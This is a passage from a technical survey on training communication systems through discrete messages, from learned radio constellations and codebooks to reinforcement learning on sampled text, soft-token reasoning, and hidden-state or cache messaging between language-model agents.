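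The method scales poorly with message length because the variance of the estimate grows with the number of signal points, just as it grew with the number of bits in the worked example of independent bits. Ait Aoudia and Hoydis used only ten points per handwritten digit and still needed larger batches to train the transmitter than the receiver. Bo and colleagues used 128 points per photograph.

Beck, Bockelmann and Dekorsy (2023), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning of Semantic Communication by Stochastic Policy Gradient*, used the score function to train a task-oriented link. The method performed about as well as training through a known channel but converged more slowly. Engineers still use it where gradients cannot pass through the hardware. *Unsupervised End-to-End Array Calibration for Multi-Target Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026) uses it to correct errors in an antenna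 array, and averages several perturbed transmissions to reduce the noise. *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026), a tutorial review, lists the feedback link and the lack of joint optimisation as the main drawbacks of alternating training. *Ten Years of Deep Learning for Wireless Communications* (2026) adds that training needs more data and computation as signals get longer or the number of antennas grows.

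| System | What the transmitter sends in training | Transmitter's gradient | SNR | Result with the messages sent in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJSCC-Q | Nearest signal point | Derivative of a softmax blend of points | Trained at 7, 10 and 16 dB | Nearly equal to the analogue link with 4,096 points |
| Bo and colleagues | Random signal point | Gumbel-Softmax, temperature 1.5 | −18 to 18 dB | 1.4 to 4.8 dB of PSNR below the analogue link at 18 dB |
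| Ait Aoudia and Hoydis | One of 256 signals, perturbed when the transmitter trains | Score function | Trained at 10 and 20 dB | Same error rate as backpropagation through a known channel |

### Telling channel mismatch from the quantisation gap

A radio link can fail in use even if it trained on exactly the hard symbols it sends, because the channel itself may differ from the one in training. Comparing a digital link with an analogue one doesn't reveal this, and neither does measuring the loss of quality when the noise rises. Each possible cause needs its own comparison:

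| Cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Quantisation gap | The same trained link on the same channel, with soft and then hard symbols |
| Channel mismatch | The hard link on the new channel, against a similar hard link trained on that channel |
| Limited constellation | A hard link against an analogue link, each trained for its own kind of signal |

The second comparison needs a link retrained for the noisier channel, because noise lowers quality even when training anticipated it. Only the shortfall from that retrained link is due to mismatch. The receivers in DeepJSCC-Q and in Bo and colleagues' link train on hard symbols, so these links have no quantisation gap unless the way they pick constellation points changes between training and testing. They fall short of the analogue link because their constellations are limited, and perhaps also because their gradients are imperfect.

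*Spectrum Adaptation of AI-Native Autoencoder Communications with Transfer Learning* (Sagduyu and Erpek, 2026) shows how badly a link can perform on a channel it wasn't trained for. The links send 8 bits in 16 uses of the channel. A link trained only with plain noise worked well on that channel, but on a fading channel with realistic hardware faults its error rate stayed high however strong the signal was, and extra antennas barely helped. A link trained on the fading channel also worked with plain noise, and one trained on both did well on both.

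The hardware faults included converters that round each number to 10 bits, but this quantisation can hardly explain the failure. The rounding steps are about 0.002 wide, while the noise at a signal strength of 20 dB per bit has a standard deviation of 0.1. Clipping of large signals could have contributed.

Retraining only the first three blocks of the transmitter and of the receiver, about 40% of the weights, recovered most of the lost performance and brought the error rate much closer to that of full retraining. Retraining the blocks with the largest gradients on the new channel instead worked better, with about the same number of weights.

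Mismatch also occurs when only the noise level changes. *Dual-Branch Vector-Quantization-Aided Satellite Digital Semantic Communication with Index Compression for High-Resolution RSI* (2026) compared satellite image links each trained at a single SNR (0, 6 or 12 dB) with one trained over 0 to 15 dB that adapts to the current SNR. The 12 dB model did well on clear channels and poorly at 0 to 3 dB, and the 0 dB model did the opposite. The adaptive model had the most even performance. On the fading channel, the error rate of Ait Aoudia and Hoydis's system stopped improving above the training SNR, because small errors in the receiver's estimate of the path began to matter.

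### Fitting the codebook to the channel

In a radio link, codebook collapse wastes signal points as well as codewords. If a link maps 16 codewords to the points of 16-QAM but uses only four codewords, 12 signal points go unused. *A Theoretically-Grounded Codebook for Digital Semantic Communications* (2025) points out that the usual codebook loss measures only the distance between features and codewords. The loss doesn't ensure that each index carries as much information as possible, and it doesn't account for the damage when noise turns one index into another.

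Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Efficiency-Aware Codebook Design for Task-Oriented Semantic Communications*, add a term to the loss that compares how often the link uses each codeword with the best distribution of signals for the channel. The term is the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each amount of probability moved by how far it moves and takes the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose four points lie at −3, −1, 1 and 3 and the link uses only the middle two, half the time each. Changing this to equal use of all four means moving a quarter of the probability from −1 to −3 and another quarter from 1 to 3, so the distance is $0.25\times2+0.25\times2=1$. Training reduces this distance by spreading the codewords out.

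The best target distribution over constellation points depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). For Gaussian noise and a fixed average power, the best input is Gaussian, with points near the centre used most. But at high SNR a small constellation should use all its points about equally, because the number of points is the main limit on the data rate. Bo and colleagues' transmitter learned both patterns without an extra loss term. Its use of the 16-QAM points looked Gaussian at −12 dB and approached a uniform distribution at 18 dB. The 2025 method combines a uniform target with a Gaussian one.

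*Less Signals, More Understanding* (2025), from the same group, tests a Wasserstein term on CIFAR-10 classification with 16, 64 and 256 codewords. All models were trained at an SNR of 12 dB and tested at SNRs from 4 to 20 dB. With 256 codewords, the new method kept its accuracy above 90%, while the three comparison systems lost accuracy sharply and became unstable. Because training used a single SNR, these results can only show that the link tolerates other conditions, not that the encoder adjusts to the channel in real time, as the paper claims. An encoder that adjusts would have to change how it uses codewords when the SNR changes, which could be tested by comparing it at each SNR with a link trained at that SNR.

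*Blind Training for Channel-Adaptive Digital Semantic Communications*, also from 2025, addresses the mismatch by adapting the link to the networks. Its system, BlindSC, trains the networks without knowledge of the channel, the transmission power or the constellation. In use, the link adjusts its transmission settings to suit both the current channel and the networks' training, so the networks don't have to be trained for every channel in advance.

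## Language models that exchange text or hidden vectors

The largest constellation in the radio links had 4,096 points, while the Llama 3 models pick each token, a word or piece of a word, from a list of about 128,000. One token therefore carries up to 17 bits. Two models that send each other text communicate through these discrete tokens. So does a single model that writes out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought), because the answer then depends on the words it wrote. Even a chain of 128 tokens has more than $10^{650}$ possible versions, so training has to estimate the gradient from samples.

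### Reinforcement learning on sampled text

The usual way to train on sampled text is reinforcement learning, and its basic update is the score-function estimator with a baseline. The model samples several responses to one prompt, and something outside the model scores each of them. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, write the update for $G$ responses as

$$\hat g=\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big(r_g-\bar r_{-g}\big)\sum_t\nabla\log p(w_{g,t}\mid \text{prompt},\,w_{g,1},\dots,w_{g,t-1}),$$

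where $r_g$ is the reward for response $g$, $w_{g,t}$ is token $t$ of that response, and the baseline $\bar r_{-g}$ is the average reward of the other responses, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 + 8, each digit is one token, and the four sampled answers are 25, 25, 27 and 15. A checker gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one. Each answer's weight is its reward minus the average reward of the other three, which is 1 − 1/3 = +2/3 for a right answer and 0 − 2/3 = −2/3 for a wrong one. If the model gave the first digit "2" a probability of 0.6, each right answer pushes the logit of "2" up by $\tfrac23\times0.4=0.27$. The answer 27 pushes it down by 0.27, although its first digit was correct. The answer 15 pushes it up by $\tfrac23\times0.6=0.4$, because making "1" less likely makes every alternative more likely. The average push is +0.17, so the correct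 digit gains overall, but only because the other three samples outweigh the push from 27.

Every token in a response gets the same weight, as in Havrylov and Titov's game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes working out which tokens contributed to the reward as an active research topic.

Variants of the method differ partly in how they compute the weight. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular variant for reasoning tasks, subtracts the average of all the rewards and divides by their standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) points out that this calculation is biased. If one response in 32 is correct, GRPO gives it a weight of 5.6, and if half are correct, it gives each correct response a weight of 1. The leave-one-out baseline above gives weights of 1 and 0.52 in these two cases. GRPO therefore puts relatively more emphasis on prompts that the model rarely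 gets right.

Score-function methods dominate for two reasons. First, they don't need a differentiable reward, and rewards often come from unit tests, mathematical checkers or people's ratings, which have no derivative. Second, they train on sampled text, so there is no train-test gap. Their drawback is variance, which is why Butt and colleagues sampled 32 responses for every prompt.

If the reward depends on a trainable network, the gradient has a second part, the derivative of the reward itself. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) trains one model to write reasoning and then answer from that reasoning alone, with a reward based on the probability of the right answer. The score function trains the writing and backpropagation trains the answering, as with a separate sender and receiver, but both gradients update the same weights.

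### A blend of words is an unfamiliar input

Some rewards have a derivative. Reward models that imitate human preferences are usually language models, so a gradient could pass from the reward back to the model that wrote the text if the tokens between them were soft. A soft token is a weighted average of word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model looks up for its input tokens. In a game where both networks start from scratch, the receiver can learn to use such averages, but a pretrained model has only been given exact word vectors as input.

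If two word vectors have the same length and are at right angles, blending them with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 gives a vector 39 degrees away from the nearer word, while weights of 0.95 and 0.05 give an angle of only 3 degrees. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that the direction matters more than the length, because the network rescales its input before each processing step. The paper also finds that the vectors of a model's most likely candidates are aligned well enough for averaging to be practical. That may be why several of the methods below keep only the top five tokens.

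*Neural Machine Translation with Gumbel-Greedy Decoding* (2017) had already reported the problem in translation models. Blended vectors made later words worse even at a low temperature, especially in a pretrained model, so the researchers switched to straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. *Token Encoding for Semantic Recovery* (2026) gives the same reason for using a straight-through gradient with a frozen receiver. *TokenChain* (2025) uses a straight-through gradient between a speech recogniser and a speech synthesiser, and the synthesiser always receives hard tokens.

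*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes a trade-off between soft and hard tokens. Soft tokens make the reward model's score unreliable, while hard tokens make the gradient inaccurate. Both errors are small when the sender is nearly certain. In *Soft-Di[M]O*, images decoded from soft and from sampled tokens differed by a mean squared error of 0.000006, but performance and stability worsened as a higher temperature spread out the weights.

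### Training on soft tokens, then writing real text

Butt and colleagues tested whether soft tokens help a model learn to reason. At each step of the chain of thought, the model averages all the word vectors, weighted by their probabilities, adds Gaussian noise, and uses the result as its next input. Because the noise makes the chain random, the model can be trained with the score function estimator, much as Ait Aoudia and Hoydis did with perturbed radio signals. This doesn't require backpropagating through the earlier soft tokens. The final answer is always ordinary text.

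The table compares models trained with hard and soft chains of thought. All of them write hard tokens when tested. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and MATH is a harder set. The first number in each cell is the percentage of questions solved in one attempt, with the model always choosing the most likely token. The second is the percentage solved at least once in 32 randomly sampled attempts.

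| Model and training questions | Test questions | Untrained | Hard training | Soft training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | GSM8K | 71.4 / 96.8 | 75.9 / 94.1 | 77.2 / 97.9 |
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | MATH | 38.0 / 82.0 | 34.6 / 72.4 | 43.5 / 84.8 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | MATH | 38.0 / 82.0 | 49.1 / 78.7 | 44.5 / 82.2 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | MATH | 44.4 / 79.8 | 20.2 / 45.4 | 44.7 / 83.9 |

Switching to hard tokens after soft training did no harm, and hard decoding generally worked best however a model had trained. Havrylov and Titov found the opposite. The results probably differ because these models had trained on real text long before the soft training began.

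Butt and colleagues conclude that soft training matches hard training on single attempts and beats it when the model gets 32 attempts. The first claim seems generous for MATH, where hard training was 4.6 points ahead with Llama and 4.3 points ahead with a Qwen model. The second is right, but much of the advantage comes from hard training making the model worse. On the 8B model, soft training did not change single-attempt accuracy on MATH, while hard training cut it by more than half.

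*SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the token scores using Gumbel-Softmax at a temperature of 0.1, and applies the score-function estimator to that noise. When the reward is above average, the update pushes the log-probability of token $i$ in proportion to $1-e^{-\epsilon_i}$, where $\epsilon_i$ is the token's Gumbel noise. For three tokens with noise of 0.2, 1.1 and −0.4, the pushes are proportional to 0.18, 0.67 and −0.49, so one sample can favour several tokens at once.

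Across three models and five maths benchmarks, this method solved a negligible 0.13 percentage points more questions than GRPO with hard tokens when given one attempt, and 2.19 points more when given 32. The models also use soft reasoning at test time, so these figures don't measure the effect of decoding it to text. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.25 or allowing improbable tokens into the blend made training collapse. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to inputs outside the space of vectors the model was pretrained on.

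A simpler use of soft tokens needs no reinforcement learning. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, start from worked solutions, run the model over the correct text, and turn its prediction at each position into a soft token. They mix each soft token with the correct word vector in random proportions and train the model to continue from the mixture. A stop-gradient blocks backpropagation through the soft tokens. Five training runs of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gave these results on GSM8K:

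| Training | Accuracy with hard decoding | Accuracy with soft decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text only | 44.7% | 41.6% |
| Mixture of correct text and soft tokens | 48.5% | 43.3% |

Soft decoding lowered the second model's score by 5.2 points, more than the new training had raised it. Training on soft tokens alone gave no improvement. Keeping only the top five candidates in each blend raised accuracy to 49.3%, but replacing the blend with the single most likely word gave 48.4%, a difference within the variation between runs. Most of the gain on this benchmark may therefore come from practice at continuing from the model's own imperfect predictions rather than from blending. On MATH, however, soft tokens did better (16.2% against 13.8%), though that test has only 500 questions. The method increases training time by 42%.

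### Passing hidden states and caches

Since 2025, several groups have replaced discrete messages between language models with continuous ones, so ordinary backpropagation works without a gradient estimator. The message can be a hidden state, the vector that a layer computes for each token, or the key-value cache, the results from every layer that a model stores and reuses when it generates the next token. Both have far more capacity than text. A hidden state in the smallest Qwen3 model has 1,024 numbers, or 16,384 bits at 16 bits each, compared with about 17 bits for a token.

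Training a language model to use the extra capacity of hidden vectors is harder. Coconut, an early method of this kind, feeds a model's last hidden state back in as its next input, gradually replacing written reasoning. Fahes and colleagues trained the same Gemma model with Coconut, and it solved 13.6% of GSM8K, against 44.7% with written reasoning and 14.0% for a model trained on answers alone. Hidden states lie even farther from ordinary inputs than soft tokens do, because they need not be averages of word vectors. Training also has to backpropagate through every step, and Butt and colleagues note that the memory this takes limited the original Coconut to six continuous steps.

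*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with no training. Its system, LatentMAS, runs four copies of one model as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The first three each generate up to 80 hidden states, and only the solver writes text. A fixed matrix maps each hidden state back towards the space of word vectors before it becomes the next input. This mapping raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3%. Each of the first three agents then passes its cache to the next agent, which places it in front of its own.

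The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. "Text agents" are the same four roles passing written messages. Time is the number of seconds a full run of the test takes.

| Test | Accuracy: one model | Accuracy: text agents | Accuracy: LatentMAS | Time: one model | Time: text agents | Time: LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 83.7% | 93.8% | 95.2% | 536 | 3,729 | 1,952 |
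| ARC-Challenge, school science | 92.6% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 338 | 5,125 | 1,136 |
| MedQA, medicine | 64.7% | 80.3% | 80.7% | 1,360 | 4,142 | 1,420 |
| HumanEval+, programming | 76.8% | 81.1% | 86.5% | 1,084 | 4,062 | 1,285 |
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 1,018 | 4,554 | 1,149 |
| GPQA, advanced science | 48.5% | 51.5% | 52.0% | 1,043 | 9,714 | 1,475 |

Zou and colleagues' headline average gain of up to 14.6% is relative to a single model, and most of it comes from using four agents. Over text agents, they report average gains of 2.8% for this chain of agents and 4.6% for an arrangement in which three specialists report to a summariser. The individual results in the paper average only about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points, respectively. LatentMAS was ahead in 35 of the 48 comparisons with text agents, behind in eight and level in five. The AIME gain in the table is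 one problem out of 30.

The speed advantage is much better supported. LatentMAS ran about four times as fast as text agents and wrote 71 to 84% fewer tokens, although one model working alone was usually faster. On hard problems, the solver also did much of its reasoning in text. For AIME 2024, the 14B system wrote about 10,600 tokens, nearly as many as the single model's 11,300. Accuracy peaked with hidden messages of 40 to 80 steps, then levelled off or fell as they got longer.

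### Messages between different models

Copying a cache works in LatentMAS because all the agents are the same model. *Agent Primitives* (2026) states that agents must share their weights and the way they encode word positions for this to work. A cache from another model uses a different internal representation, and *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) reports that attempts to reuse a cache across models repeatedly fail without training.

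Cache-to-Cache, a 2025 method, trains an adapter network to translate one model's cache for another. It converts the cache token by token, so both models must have the same text. That rules out the most useful case, where one agent has information the other lacks. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) trains an adapter that sends a compressed summary of the new information. In early experiments with different contexts, it produced 23% more exactly correct answers and was 8.5 times as fast as communicating by text. With shared contexts, a 13-megabyte version could be more accurate than a 956-megabyte Cache-to-Cache adapter. Each adapter still serves one sender and one receiver, so ten different models would need 90 adapters to all communicate this way. Communicating by text requires no adapters.

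*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2026), a self-described feasibility study, also trains agents to exchange hidden states across different models, and reports inference up to 24 times as fast when it compresses the messages. *Learning to Communicate* (2026) trains whole teams end to end, using caches as the differentiable message between agents. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a four-agent system trained by shared gradients that was a few percentage points more accurate than its rivals and twice as fast, but warns that passing gradients through several models can make training unstable.

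### Turning vectors back into symbols

Text has practical advantages that accuracy doesn't measure. People can read it, it takes little storage to log, and an unrelated model can use it without an adapter. Most teams of agents in use still rely on text. *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory* (2025) keeps the text and sends hidden-state information alongside it, for agents built on the same model.

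Converting a vector message to text after training works badly if nothing in training encouraged it. When Fahes and colleagues looked up the most likely word for each of Coconut's hidden states, they got repetitive sequences with no readable meaning. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) instead makes the conversion part of its method, turning the continuous states into discrete tokens and adding them to the model's vocabulary. The model then trains on them as it does on words, including by reinforcement learning. On five reasoning benchmarks, this method beat earlier latent methods, with reasoning up to 20 times shorter. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) also argues that discrete tokens alone can give a model the efficiency of hidden-state reasoning. The new tokens are not English, so another model would have to learn them, but they can be sent over a digital link and need no continuous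 approximation during training.
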